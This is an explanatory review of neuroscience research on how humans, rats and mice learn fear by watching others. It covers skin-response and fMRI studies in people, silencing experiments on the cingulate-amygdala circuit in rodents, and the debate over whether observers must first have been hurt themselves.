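In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared all three ways of learning in one study, using pictures of faces as the cues. One group received mild shocks with a particular face. Another group watched a video of someone else receiving the shocks, after being told that they would go through a similar procedure immediately afterwards. The third group was only told to expect shocks with that face. Phelps and Banaji report that all three groups had similar skin responses when the face was clearly visible.

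The researchers also showed the faces so briefly that participants were unaware of them. People who had received shocks or watched the video still responded to the dangerous face, but the instructed group showed no sign of a response.

The similar responses to visible faces had concealed a difference between watching and being told. If observers had only inferred from the video that a certain face meant shocks, they would have had the same knowledge as the instructed group, and should also have failed to respond to a face they could not consciously see. They did respond, so watching had apparently had an effect closer to that of being shocked.

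Phelps and LeDoux describe a possible mechanism. Animal studies suggest that sensory information reaches the amygdala by two routes, a quick, crude route through the thalamus and a slower, more accurate route through the cortex. The quick route might make a walker jump at a curved stick before recognising that it is not a snake. In people conditioned with shocks, a cue too brief to notice produced joint activity in the amygdala and two structures that may belong to the quick route, but a clearly visible cue did not. Direct experience and observation may both let a cue trigger fear through the quick route, whereas a verbal warning may work only after the person has recognised the cue.

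If so, a warning protects distracted people less well than watching someone else get hurt. A gardener who has heard that a certain spider is dangerous may react properly to one on a wall but not to one moving at the edge of vision. Someone who has watched a friend get bitten might recoil from that second spider before knowing why.

This conclusion needs some caution because the instructed group's response may have been too small to detect, and the groups differed in more than whether they learned through words. The video repeatedly paired the cue with someone's distress, while the instructed group experienced no upsetting event with the cue. Repeating the instruction or adding a vivid description of an injury might have worked better.

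A response to an unseen face does not show that the original learning was unconscious. *Watch and Learn* describes an experiment in which people watched a friend receive shocks. Observers who understood which cue went with the shocks later showed a larger difference in bodily response between the cues than observers who did not. People may therefore need to notice the connection while watching, even if they can later react to the cue without noticing it.

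### A film in the scanner

Similar skin responses suggest similar circuits but cannot show which brain regions are involved. In *Learning fears by observing others*, Olsson, Nearing and Phelps (2007) therefore scanned people while they learned by watching and again when they faced the cue themselves.

The participants watched a film of an actor who appeared to be taking part in a conditioning experiment. The actor received shocks while seeing a coloured shape, and looked afraid and distressed. The participants expected the same treatment. They then took part themselves and saw the shapes from the film, but received no shocks.

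The amygdala was active both during the film and during the test, when participants' skin responses showed that they had learned to fear the shape. The amygdala therefore appears to be involved both in learning fear by observation and in expressing it. This further suggests that learning by watching is more like learning from being shocked than learning from instruction is.

The response during the film is harder to interpret because the participants knew their own turn was coming. It could have come from distress at the other person's pain, dread of their own turn, or learning to connect the shape with harm. These may well occur together in ordinary life, since people pay close attention to an accident that could happen to them next. But the experiment cannot show that seeing a stranger hurt would have the same effect on an observer who expected to be safe.

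Dobbs and Ochsner also note, in *Learning fear by watching*, that activity in the amygdala, the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted how well the participants learned. The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, is strongly associated with understanding what other people think and feel. Its activity suggests that observers were interpreting the actor's behaviour as well as linking a shape with an unpleasant sight. For example, an observer has to take a jerk of the arm as a reaction to a shock rather than a twitch. This fits Seymour Berger's 1962 experiment, in which a pretended shock was enough as long as the observers believed it was real.

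Differences in attention might also explain the prediction. People who watched the film more closely might have had more activity in all three regions and learned more, even if the prefrontal activity did not contribute to the learning. Dobbs and Ochsner leave open whether the prefrontal cortex influences learning in the amygdala.

Olsson, Nearing and Phelps suggest that fears acquired indirectly may be as powerful as those from direct experience. The skin responses in the 2004 experiment support this for mild shocks and a test soon afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence about severe injuries or fears that last for years. *A common neural network differentially mediates direct and social fear learning* (2018) later found that direct and social fear learning had indistinguishable effects on behaviour and used the same network, although information flowed through it differently.

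### Mothers' faces and frightening stories

The adults in these experiments already knew what pain feels like and what a grimace means. Young children have had much less time to learn either, but they can also pick up fears from others.

In a 2002 experiment by Gerull and Rapee, toddlers saw a rubber snake and a rubber spider. Their mothers reacted to one with a fearful or disgusted face and to the other with a cheerful one. When the toys appeared again, the mothers kept their faces neutral, so any difference in the toddlers' reactions had to come from what they had learned. The toddlers showed more fear of the toy that their mothers had reacted to with fear or disgust, and avoided it more.

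Girls avoided the toys more than boys did. The researchers suggested that toddlers may be more sensitive to a parent of their own sex, but they could not test this because only mothers took part. The choice of toys is also a limitation, because a toddler who learns to avoid a rubber snake might not learn as readily to avoid a harmless-looking object. Cook and Mineka's monkeys had learned to fear a toy snake but not flowers.

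According to *Watch and Learn*, experiments have found this kind of learning in infants as young as 12 months. The review argues that a child may be able to learn from a parent's fear without sharing it, just by recognising that the parent is afraid. Toddlers can understand basic emotions in a caregiver's face by about 15 months.

Children also learn from other children. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an experiment in which young children watched films of peers approaching a wooden box. Seeing the encounter go well made the children less inclined to avoid the same box.

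Field and Lawson (2003) studied verbal information instead, telling children frightening things about one unfamiliar Australian marsupial, pleasant things about another, and nothing about a third. The frightening information made children more afraid of the animal. Since children may say what they think an adult wants to hear, the researchers also used less direct measures. In a computer task, the children associated that animal more readily with unpleasant words. They were also slower to approach a box they thought contained it.

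Watching and being told can reinforce each other. Photographs of frightened faces can teach schoolchildren to fear unfamiliar animals. To produce lasting fear in young children, however, *Watch and Learn* recommends giving them some negative information about the animal first. This makes the experiments work better, but makes it hard to tell how much the children learned from the faces.

In one experiment, children aged 8–12, adolescents and adults watched a video of a 14-year-old receiving shocks. The difference in skin responses to the dangerous and safe cues was similar across the three groups, but adolescents reported less difference in fear between the cues than adults did. In another experiment, children's bodily responses differed between the cues, but the children could not express the difference in words. Patients with hippocampal damage show a similar pattern, though children may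 simply find it harder to describe or rate their fears.

It is not clear whether children learn fear better from a parent than from a stranger. Two studies of children aged 6–12 found no difference, but a third, of participants aged 6–17, found stronger learning from their own parent. Children may still learn more from their parents in everyday life, because they see their parents' reactions far more often.

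### What brain scans can show about necessity

Children's avoidance reveals little about the brain circuits behind it. Scans of adults show only which regions are active during fear, and a region can be active without being needed. It might, for instance, receive a copy of a signal that causes sweating by another route. To show that a region is necessary, researchers must find that the response weakens or disappears when the region is damaged or silenced.

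A scan cannot show that a region is unnecessary either. Kredlow and colleagues point out that meta-analyses of fMRI studies of direct threat learning have failed to find the expected response in the amygdala, despite strong evidence from patients and rodents that it is critical. One reason may be that the response occurs mainly early in training, so averaging over a whole session can hide it. Blurring may also contribute. The human amygdala has a volume of slightly more than one cubic centimetre. Smoothing the images and averaging them over a group makes the effective resolution coarser than one centimetre, so it is very hard to separate the nuclei inside.

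Results for observation have been more consistent. A more recent study, *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning involves the amygdala*, found that seeing a demonstrator in pain activated the left amygdala and left insula, in line with earlier meta-analyses. This makes the 2007 result more likely to be real, but does not show that people need either region to learn by watching.

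Activity in a brain region also does not show exactly what a person feels. Dobbs and Ochsner give the example of someone watching a beating, who may feel angry while the victim feels afraid. Similar activity in their brains would not show that they felt the same emotion.

Patients with amygdala damage provide part of the missing evidence. SP and others like her show that bodily responses to a conditioned cue depend on the amygdala, and the patients of Funayama and colleagues suggest that instructed fear also depends on it, or at least on the left amygdala. Phelps and LeDoux warn that the damage nearly always extends beyond one structure and often happened years before the test, giving the brain time to compensate. If the amygdala was damaged before learning began, it is also hard to tell whether the patient failed to learn the fear or only failed to express it.

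These patient experiments tested shocks and verbal threats, not observation, so the evidence that people need the amygdala to learn by watching was still indirect in 2007. Researchers could test this more directly in mice. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* recounts that silencing the connection from the anterior cingulate cortex to the basolateral amygdala while a demonstrator was being shocked reduced the observer's fear.

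## The mouse brain circuit for learning fear by watching, 2010–2026

To test whether mice need a brain region to learn by watching, researchers can briefly switch it off and see whether the mice still learn.

Researchers can test whether a brain region is involved in this learning by injecting it with a local anaesthetic such as lidocaine, which temporarily stops nerve cells from signalling. Control mice get salt water in the same place. If the drugged mice learn less, the region probably contributes something that learning requires. If mice get the drug only before they watch, their brains work normally during the next day's test, so a lack of fear suggests that they never learned it. If they get the drug only before the test, they have already had the chance to learn, so a lack of fear suggests that they cannot recall it or cannot show it.

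Lidocaine affects everything near the needle, including nerve fibres that only pass through. Optogenetics, which controls cells with light, is more selective. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into cells of one region, and the protein spreads along their fibres to the ends. If the protein is halorhodopsin, yellow light silences the cells. Experimenters can therefore silence mainly the connection from region A to region B by putting the gene into A and shining the light on B. Control mice get the same surgery and light, but their virus carries only the gene for a fluorescent marker.

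Both methods can give misleading results. A mouse might freeze less because it has become restless or stopped paying attention, so researchers also need to test other behaviour. If silencing has no effect, the silencing may have been incomplete, or another route may have compensated.

### Two chambers and a transparent wall

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Observational fear learning involves affective pain system and Cav1.2 Ca2+ channels*, put two male mice in neighbouring chambers separated by a transparent partition. One mouse, the demonstrator, received repeated foot shocks while the other, the observer, watched. Observers froze while watching, and froze again the next day when they returned alone to the same chamber. They did not freeze in an unfamiliar chamber, so they had learned to fear a particular place.

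Other observers were behind an opaque partition and froze much less on both days. They still froze a little, which suggests that sounds and smells also carried some of the information.

Observers froze more on both days when the demonstrator was a sibling. Males also froze more for a female mating partner than for an unrelated female if the pair had lived together for at least ten weeks, but not if they had lived together for one week or four to five weeks. Mates are not kin, so familiarity alone can apparently strengthen the fear, although these groups had only 6 to 12 mice each. Siblings and long-term mates had a stronger effect even behind the opaque partition, so observers could respond to a mouse's familiarity without seeing it.

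Jeon and colleagues thought this might be a simple form of empathy. They also considered that the observer might just be alarmed by a mouse leaping about nearby. The effect of familiarity counts somewhat against the second explanation, since a stranger should be at least as threatening as a sibling.

### Needed for learning but not for recall

Pain signals reach the cortex by two main pathways through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The sensory pathway conveys where the pain is and how strong it is. The other conveys how unpleasant the pain is, and runs through the mediodorsal and parafascicular nuclei of the thalamus to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Jeon and colleagues injected lidocaine into parts of both pathways and into the lateral amygdala, part of the basolateral amygdala (BLA).

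| Region silenced in the observer | Drug given before watching | Drug given before the next day's test |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | Less fear on both days | Normal fear |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | Less fear on both days | Not tested |
| Parafascicular thalamus | Less fear on both days | Not tested |
| Sensory thalamus | Normal fear | Not tested |
| Lateral amygdala | Less fear on both days | Less fear |

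Observer mice showed normal fear after an injection into the sensory thalamus, even though the same injection weakened their reactions to their own pain. The drug was therefore working, and the observers could learn fear without that pathway. They apparently needed the part of the pain system that makes pain unpleasant, even though nothing painful was happening to them.

The memory is probably stored outside the ACC, because mice whose ACC was inactive during the test froze as much as the controls. The lateral amygdala is a good candidate, since silencing it disrupted both learning and recall. Jeon and colleagues concluded that the ACC helps to create the fear and that the amygdala is essential for both learning and storing it. The recall result could also mean that mice need the amygdala to freeze, wherever the memory is stored.

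Silencing the ACC did not stop mice from learning from their own shocks. This conflicts with the experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which a drug in the ACC abolished the memories that foot shocks normally produce. Keum and Shin (2019), in *Neural Basis of Observational Fear Learning*, list several other studies on each side. They suggest the researchers may have targeted different parts of the ACC, a large structure with several functions.

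Jeon and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the ACC and the lateral amygdala of seven observers. Theta rhythms, slow waves of 4 to 7 cycles per second, grew stronger in both regions. The correlation between the two regions' rhythms rose from almost zero (0.01) before the first shock to the demonstrator to 0.22 after the last. The regions may have been exchanging information, but the observers were also freezing much more by then, and the rhythm may have accompanied the freezing.

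In a final experiment, the researchers deleted the gene for part of Cav1.2, a channel that lets calcium into nerve cells, in the ACC. These mice learned less by watching and reacted less to painful injections of formalin and acetic acid. They learned normally from their own shocks and behaved normally in tests of anxiety, object recognition and fear of a predator, so general fearlessness or poor memory cannot explain the deficit. However, losing the channel might simply make ACC cells less excitable, so it may have no special role in social learning.

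Other researchers have since weakened and strengthened observers' fear by changing activity in the ACC. Keum and Shin describe an experiment on cells that release the signalling molecule somatostatin and restrain the ACC's main output cells. Observers froze more when the experimenters suppressed the somatostatin cells and less when they activated them.

### The right side of the brain

In 2012 Kim and colleagues silenced the ACC on one side at a time and found that observational fear learning depended on the right ACC but not the left. Silencing either side of the thalamus impaired learning to a similar degree, so the asymmetry seems to arise mainly in the cortex.

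Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended this finding to the amygdala. In *Hemispherically lateralized rhythmic oscillations in the cingulate-amygdala circuit drive affective empathy*, they report that observational fear depends on projections in both directions between the right anterior cingulate cortex and the right basolateral amygdala. According to *Social circuits and their dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder*, it also depends on rhythms of 5–7 cycles per second in this circuit, which depend on the hippocampus. This makes it more likely that the theta rhythms reported in 2010 contributed to the fear rather than merely accompanying it.

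### A warning cue and five groups of mice

Jeon and colleagues' mice learned to fear a place. In *Corticoamygdala transfer of socially-derived information gates observational learning*, Allsop, Wichmann and colleagues (2018) wanted mice to learn that a particular cue predicts harm, so that the researchers could follow the activity of single cells from one presentation of the cue to the next.

The demonstrator, the observer's cage mate, stood on a metal floor behind a clear, perforated divider and received 30 pairings of a cue with a shock. The cue was a light and a tone lasting 20 seconds, and a two-second shock began halfway through. The next day the researchers put the observer alone on the metal floor and presented the cue without shocks. They measured how much more the observer froze during the cue than in the 20 seconds before.

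They compared five groups of four to seven mice. Some had received one shock of their own, without a cue, just before watching.

| Own shock beforehand | What the mouse watched | Extra freezing to the cue while watching | Extra freezing to the cue the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cage mate, cue paired with shock | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Cage mate, cue and shock at unrelated times | No | No |
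| Yes | Empty chamber, cue paired with shock | No | No |
| No | Cage mate, cue paired with shock | Yes | No clear increase |
| No | Empty chamber, cue paired with shock | No | No |

The mice that watched cues and shocks unrelated to each other saw just as much suffering, so distress at seeing it cannot explain the fear of the cue. The mice that faced an empty chamber show that this fear was not just jumpiness at any tone after an earlier shock. Without an earlier shock, mice froze while watching but showed no clear memory the next day.

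The researchers tested the mice on the floor where they had received their own shock, so the mice might have been afraid of the floor. The researchers therefore tested another group in a new box with fresh bedding. These mice also froze more when the cue came on, which shows that they had learned about the cue itself.

### From the cingulate to the amygdala

Allsop and colleagues then recorded from single cells as observers watched. In the ACC, about 47% of cells responded to the cue, whether or not it predicted the cage mate's shock. In the BLA, however, 18 of the 47 cells that responded to the cue changed their response during training when cue and shock came together, compared with 2 of 38 when they did not.

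ACC cells changed their firing earlier in training than BLA cells did. The researchers at first thought that the ACC might learn the link between cue and shock and then pass it on. But ACC cells had also changed their background firing, before the cue came on. So the researchers proposed instead that the demonstrator's distress puts the ACC into a state in which it responds more strongly to anything important. The ACC sends information about the distress to the BLA during the cue, and the BLA links the two.

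To see what signals the ACC sends to the BLA, the researchers had to find the ACC cells whose fibres reach the BLA. They used two viruses, one of which travels backwards along nerve fibres, to put a light-activated protein into only those cells. They counted a cell as one of them if it fired within 8 milliseconds of a flash of blue light. Of the 16 cells they identified, 10 (63%) became more active during the cue. Only 38% of the cells with no apparent link to this pathway responded to the cue at all.

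They next silenced the ACC's fibres in the BLA during some cues but not others. Silencing reduced the share of BLA cells that responded to the cue from 44% to 29%. The BLA therefore got some of its information about the cue from the ACC, but many cells responded without that input.

Finally, the researchers tested behaviour by silencing the connection during every cue while the observers watched. These mice froze as much as the controls on the first day, but the next day the cue increased their freezing less than it did in the controls. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, estimated from the reported test statistics. Silencing the connection only during the next day's test had no detectable effect, which matches what Jeon and colleagues had found for the ACC as a whole.

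Silencing had no significant effect on mice that learned from their own shocks. Kay Tye, the senior researcher, explains in MIT's account of the work that an animal having the experience itself does not need to get information from another animal.

The connection also affected more natural behaviour. Control mice that had watched a large, aggressive mouse attack their cage mate later avoided the aggressor. Mice did not avoid it if the researchers had silenced the connection during the attack. In another experiment, silencing made mice spend less time with a harmless young mouse, though they explored a new object as usual. The connection may therefore help process social information in general. A mouse that takes less interest in other mice might also learn less from watching them, although the researchers found no difference in how observers startled or turned towards the demonstrator.

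### How strong is the evidence for a special route?

Keum and Shin were not convinced that the silencing experiment had shown what the connection does. They pointed out that the observers' freezing during training did not change, and that the mice froze so much before the cue on the test day that the result was hard to interpret. Testing the mice where they had been hurt probably added to that freezing. The first objection is less serious if the immediate reaction and the lasting memory depend on different circuits, as Allsop and colleagues' result suggests.

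The comparison with direct learning is also weaker than it appears. Among mice that learned from their own shocks, the silenced and control groups differed by about half a standard deviation. With 17 mice, that difference was far from significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Receiving a foot shock also teaches fear much more strongly than seeing one, so direct learning may survive a disturbance that disrupts observational learning. Jeon and colleagues' similar result with lidocaine makes it more plausible that the two kinds of learning really differ.

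Researchers also disagree about when the connection matters. Allsop and colleagues found no detectable effect when they silenced it only during the shocks. Yet *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* describes an earlier experiment in which silencing it only then reduced observers' fear. Mice in the earlier experiment had no warning tone, so the shock was the most informative moment, whereas Allsop and colleagues' observers could have used the whole 20-second cue.

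Studies also disagree about the connection from the BLA back to the ACC. Allsop and colleagues silenced it and found no apparent effect on observational learning, but Kim and colleagues later reported that observational fear depends on the connections in both directions.

### A separate route for another's pain

An animal can acquire another's pain as well as its fear. *I Feel Your Pain* (Sukel, 2021) describes experiments by Monique Smith, Robert Malenka and a colleague in which a mouse spent an hour with a cage mate whose paw was painfully inflamed. For about four hours afterward, the healthy mouse was more sensitive to pain in its own paws.

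This effect depended on a connection from the ACC to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. When the researchers silenced this connection during the hour the mice spent together, the healthy mouse's sensitivity increased less, but the injured mouse's pain did not change. When they stimulated the connection, the healthy mouse's sensitivity lasted for days.

The researchers then tested fear in the same animals, using the procedure in Smith (2021), *Observational fear response (Social Transfer of Fear)*. Observers received two shocks in another room one day and watched a mouse receive 24 shocks the next. A day later, they returned to the observation chamber for ten minutes. Silencing the connection from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) to the nucleus accumbens affected neither their freezing while watching nor their memory, but the connection from the ACC to the basolateral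 amygdala (BLA) was necessary for the fear.

The ACC therefore sends out more than one signal of another's suffering. One set of its fibres helps to make a bystander's body more sensitive, and another helps the bystander learn about danger. The fear experiment also replicated Allsop and colleagues' main finding in a different laboratory, using a place instead of a tone as the signal of danger.

### Different activity for one's own shock and another's

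In 2024, Shana Silverstein and colleagues tested whether an observer's brain simply treats another's shock as a weaker version of its own, in which case both events should produce similar patterns of activity (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2024). They used a tiny microscope to record many cells at once in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that receives input from the rear part of the ACC. The mice first watched another mouse receive shocks and later received shocks themselves.

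The patterns differed enough that a decoder, a program trained to guess from the cells' activity what is happening, could distinguish watching from direct experience. Brain activity drifts over time, so the decoder might simply have been detecting the date of the recording, but it could not reliably distinguish two separate sessions of watching.

Mice also freeze more when they receive the shocks themselves, so the patterns might have differed only because of the freezing. To check this, the researchers compared the ten observed shocks with the most freezing and the ten direct shocks with the least. The mice froze about 72% of the time in the observed set and 61% in the direct set, but the patterns still differed. Some of that difference must come from the shock itself, because a mouse gets a current through its feet only when it is shocked directly, so the difference alone does not show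 that the brain represents who is being hurt.

The region was necessary for observational fear learning. As with the ACC, silencing it only at recall made no difference. Its activity predicted when a mouse was about to switch between freezing and moving. Its fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps control defensive behaviour, kept observers from freezing too much. Inputs from the amygdala and the hippocampus had opposite effects on freezing.

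However, stimulating the output to the midbrain also reduced freezing in mice that were receiving shocks themselves. The prefrontal cortex may therefore represent watching and receiving shocks differently but use some of the same outputs to control the animal's behavior.

### Silencing the cells without changing the behaviour

Jeon and colleagues found that observers need both the mediodorsal thalamus and the ACC. One possible explanation is that the thalamus sends the ACC information about another's pain. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* tested this by recording from ACC cells while silencing their incoming fibres from the mediodorsal thalamus.

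Observers watched a stranger receive 20 shocks, and the researchers used light to silence the fibres during only the last ten. Of 391 cells recorded in three mice, 27 responded to the stranger's shocks, and 26 of those stopped responding when the light was on. The observers still froze as much as before.

These cells' response to the shocks may not be necessary for the observer to freeze, but the researchers suggest other explanations for the result. Their light reached only part of the right ACC, and other inputs to the ACC, or other targets of the thalamus, may have compensated. They expect that more complete silencing would reduce the fear. The comparison of freezing also used only five sessions. It covered only freezing during the shocks, so it is weak evidence of what the mice would have remembered.

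The figure of 26 out of 27 is weak evidence. A cell counted as responsive if it was more active during the shocks than in 95% of randomly shuffled versions of its own recording. About 20 of the 391 cells would meet that standard by chance, and only 27 met it. Cells that met it by chance in the first ten shocks would mostly fail to do so in the next ten, with or without the light. The light also always came in the second half, when the observers might have been getting used to the shocks. Alternating the two conditions, as Allsop and colleagues did, would have been a stronger test.

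A few cells did the opposite and responded only when the light was on. The researchers suggest that the thalamus normally restrains these cells through inhibitory cells, but some of their responses may have been chance findings. Responsive cells were much rarer in the mice than in rats, where an earlier study found that they made up 61.7% of the ACC cells recorded. Rats also freeze more than mice when they watch another animal receive shocks.

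### Pupils and a map of the whole brain

In most of these experiments, researchers examined one or two regions they already suspected were involved. Caldarelli, Zucca and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks*, instead searched most of the brain. They also replaced freezing with a more sensitive measure, pupil widening, which reflects arousal.

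The study used 32 mice, half of them female. Each mouse stood on a small treadmill with its head held still and received tail shocks of various strengths, then later watched another mouse receive them. When the mice were shocked, they ran and their pupils widened. When they watched, their pupils widened but their running did not change, so measuring only movement would have missed the reaction.

An opaque screen reduced the pupil response but did not eliminate it, much as Jeon and colleagues had found with freezing. A silent video of a shocked mouse also produced a response, which was smaller when the video was upside down and smaller still when the researchers scrambled the image but kept its brightness, contrast and motion. Mice therefore seem to recognise something about the other mouse's body, and do not just react to sudden movement.

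Mice that were sensitive to their own shocks were not especially sensitive to those of others (the correlation between the two thresholds was only 0.08). An observer's threshold was more closely related to its demonstrator's, with a correlation of 0.39 when the researchers measured the demonstrator's pupils and 0.13 when they measured its running. They take this difference as further evidence that observers respond to distress and not merely to movement, but with 32 pairs it is too small to be conclusive.

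The researchers mapped brain activity by staining for c-Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. They compared seven observers, seven demonstrators and six control mice, which had received and seen shocks earlier in the study but did neither in that session. Of 169 regions, 44 were more active in demonstrators than in control mice. All 44 were also more active in observers, as were another 44 that were not significantly more active in demonstrators. The shared regions included the BLA, while a group of hippocampal regions was significantly more active only in observers.

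The 44 extra regions that reached significance in observers are not necessarily specific to watching. With six or seven mice per group, a region could easily reach significance in observers and narrowly miss it in demonstrators. If watching a shock does involve more of the brain than receiving one, it may be because an observer has more to work out, such as what is happening and to whom. The study also did not test whether the observers learned anything, so the map shows a reaction to another mouse's pain and not a memory of danger.

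### Shared or distinct?

The whole-brain map and the prefrontal recordings are compatible because they concern different scales. The map seems to support the idea that an observer's brain reproduces the demonstrator's state, and the recordings seem to contradict it. But the same region can be active when an animal is in pain and when it watches another in pain, even if different cells respond. Caldarelli and colleagues accept that c-Fos counts cannot show whether the same cells respond in both cases.

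Better evidence for sharing comes from recordings of the rat ACC cells mentioned earlier, which respond both to the animal's own pain and to another rat's. Keum and Shin add that most of these cells did not respond to a tone the rat had learned to fear, so they seem to respond to pain more than to fear in general. Such cells could let another rat's pain replace the observer's own in the conditioning scheme. But Keum and Shin note that recordings alone cannot show whether the cells cause the observer's fear.

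The silencing experiments suggest that the two kinds of learning differ mainly in how information about harm reaches the amygdala. Observational learning apparently requires the ACC, which direct learning can often do without. Once the information arrives, both seem to rely on the amygdala to link a cue or place with harm. This fits the finding that in people, direct and social learning use the same network but information flows through it differently. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuit for Vicarious Fear Reveals How We Feel Others’ Pain* reports that a later study by Hee-Sup Shin's group also found a circuit that distinguishes fear for others from fear for oneself.

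The rats in the ACC recordings and the mice in the whole-brain map had all received shocks before they watched, which also complicates the evidence for shared cells and regions. Seeing another animal's shock may have reminded them of their own, so activity that looks like shared pain could be partly memory. It might be weaker or absent in an animal that had never been hurt.

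## Whether the observer must have been hurt first, 2011–2026

If animals can learn by watching only after they have felt the same pain themselves, watching can spare them further injuries but not the first. In the opening example, about 49 of a hundred animals die if each learns alone, and fewer than one dies if all can learn by watching. If each must first survive a contact of its own, each takes the one-in-five risk of death once, and about 20 die.

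### Rats and mice with and without earlier shocks

In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011), Atsak, Orre and colleagues gave some female rats four one-second shocks, and a fifth the next day as a reminder. Naive rats spent the same time in the chamber without shocks. Later, in a different chamber, each rat sat behind a clear, perforated wall while a cage mate received five shocks. Once these shocks began, the experienced rats froze for over 20% of the time, while the naive rats did not freeze significantly more than before.

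The experienced rats froze much less when a plastic floor kept the shocks from reaching the demonstrator, so they were not just reacting to the noise of the equipment.

Atsak and colleagues suggest that a rat receiving a shock learns to link pain with the sounds of its own squeaking and running, and with the silence when it freezes, so hearing these from another rat later frightens it. But the earlier shocks might also have made the rats more anxious in general, or more attentive to other rats, and they did spend more time near the demonstrator. The researchers proposed giving another group an equally intense stress of a different kind, such as ice water. If general anxiety explains the freezing, that group should freeze as much as the shocked rats.

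Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition of a Shared Experience*, ran a similar test in mice. One group received six shocks, another swam for two minutes in water too deep to stand in, and a third stayed in the home cage. The next day, each mouse watched another mouse receive six shocks. The observers that had been shocked themselves froze for over 20% of the time on average, and for up to 40% after the last shock. The other two groups froze for about 2–5% of the time. Previously shocked observers froze very little if the other mouse received no shocks.

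This is good evidence against general anxiety as the explanation, but Sanders and colleagues did not show that a short swim in water at 22 °C was as stressful as six shocks. They also excluded shocked mice that had not learned to fear the first chamber, which may have removed some of the least fearful animals from that group only. Freezing also varied widely around the average, with most shocked observers freezing for less than 20% of the time and a minority for much more.

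### Unhurt observers that reacted or learned

Other experiments show that an observer does not always need a shock of its own. Naive mice froze while watching in experiments by Jeon and colleagues and by Allsop and colleagues. Jeon's mice also feared the place the next day, but Allsop's kept no reliable memory of the cue. Sanders and colleagues point out that Jeon's demonstrators received more shocks than theirs, and that those shocks were stronger, longer and closer together. Naive observers may need to see more severe harm before they react.

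Han, Bruls and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats*, gave demonstrators shocks of 1.5 milliamps (mA), nearly twice the current that Atsak and colleagues had used. They compared nine naive male observers with nine that had received four milder shocks. The experienced observers froze more than at baseline from the second shock onward, and the naive ones from the third. The researchers then estimated how closely an observer's freezing followed the demonstrator's:

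Experienced: F(observer) = 0.11 + 0.69 × F(demonstrator)

Naive: F(observer) = 0.38 × F(demonstrator)

F is the proportion of time spent freezing. If a demonstrator freezes for 80% of the time, the equations predict that an experienced observer will freeze for about 66% of the time and a naive one for 30%. Earlier pain therefore roughly doubled the observer's freezing but was not necessary for it.

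| Experiment | Shocks to the demonstrator | Did naive observers freeze while watching? | Were they afraid the next day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, mice | More and stronger than in Sanders and colleagues' experiment | Yes | Yes, of the place |
| Atsak and colleagues, female rats | Five, 5 seconds each, 0.8 mA | No clear increase | Not tested |
| Sanders and colleagues, mice | Six, 1 second each, 0.7 mA | No | Not tested |
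| Allsop and colleagues, mice | Thirty, 2 seconds each, after a cue | Yes | No clear increase |
| Han and colleagues, male rats | Five, 1 second each, 1.5 mA | Yes, but less than experienced ones | Not tested |

Naive observers generally reacted when the demonstrator received many shocks or strong ones. But this pattern comes from comparing experiments in different laboratories, which also differed in other ways. Han's rats were male, for example, and male rats generally freeze more than females. Species is a less likely explanation, since Charron and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found similar levels of emotional contagion in rats and mice.

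The last column matters most for learning, and only two of the five experiments tested it. Evidence from other designs is mixed. Charron and colleagues describe an experiment by Bruchey and colleagues in which a rat learned to fear a tone and then met a naive rat, which also came to freeze at the tone. Atsak and colleagues, however, cite a study in which another rat's learned fear made experienced rats freeze but not naive ones.

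Naive observers may also learn something that does not show at once. In *Prior observation of fear learning enhances subsequent self-experienced fear learning* (2019), mice first watched another mouse's fear conditioning and then went through it themselves. They remembered their own shocks better than mice that had not watched. Their own conditioning also tended to reactivate the hippocampal cells that had been active while they watched. Neither effect appeared if the mice watched in one place and received their shocks in another. So watching left a memory, but the benefit appeared only after the mice had been shocked themselves.

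### Contagion or a learned danger signal

These results fit two accounts of why observers react. On the emotional contagion account, another animal's distress directly produces distress in the observer, perhaps through the cells in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) that respond both to the observer's own pain and to the other animal's. Earlier pain may strengthen this reaction but is not required for it. On the learned-signal account, another animal's freezing is a cue, like a tone, that means nothing to the observer until it has learned that freezing goes with pain. An animal can learn this from its own freezing, a process called auto-conditioning.

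The accounts make different predictions about a rat that is shocked but does not freeze afterwards. Contagion should still make it respond when another rat suffers, because it has felt the pain itself. But if the response depends on having linked freezing with pain, the rat should not respond to another rat's freezing, since it has had no chance to learn that link.

In *Freezing Displayed by Others Is a Learned Cue of Danger*, Cruz, Heinemans and colleagues (2020) found that rats that received a shock and then froze later responded to another rat's freezing. Rats taken out of the box immediately after the shock, before they could freeze, did not respond later. Neither did rats that froze without a shock or were only stressed. But rats did respond if the researchers had used light to make them freeze and paired this with a shock.

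Taking a rat out early might also have weakened its memory of the shock in general. The experiment with light makes this less likely, because the researchers added freezing instead of preventing it. According to a report by the research group's funder, Fundação Bial (2014), rats that had learned to fear a place without freezing also did not respond to another rat's freezing.

The rats seem to detect silence. *Learning what's dangerous is costly* (2020) explains that a freezing rat stops rustling, and that part of the auditory thalamus has many cells that respond when a sound stops. When the researchers blocked this area, experienced rats no longer reacted to sudden silence. The area connects to the lateral amygdala, which was also involved. Silence does not resemble pain, so it is hard to see why it would frighten a rat that had not learned what it meant.

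Rats may learn the meaning of alarm calls in the same way. *Rats Learn to Freeze to 22-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations through "Autoconditioning"* (Parsana, Moran and Brown, 2012) reports that rats can learn to freeze to these calls by associating their own calls with the shocks they receive. Yet when Atsak and colleagues played recorded calls to rats that had been shocked, the rats froze no more than they did to control sounds, possibly because some of them had not called during their own shocks and so could not have learned the association.

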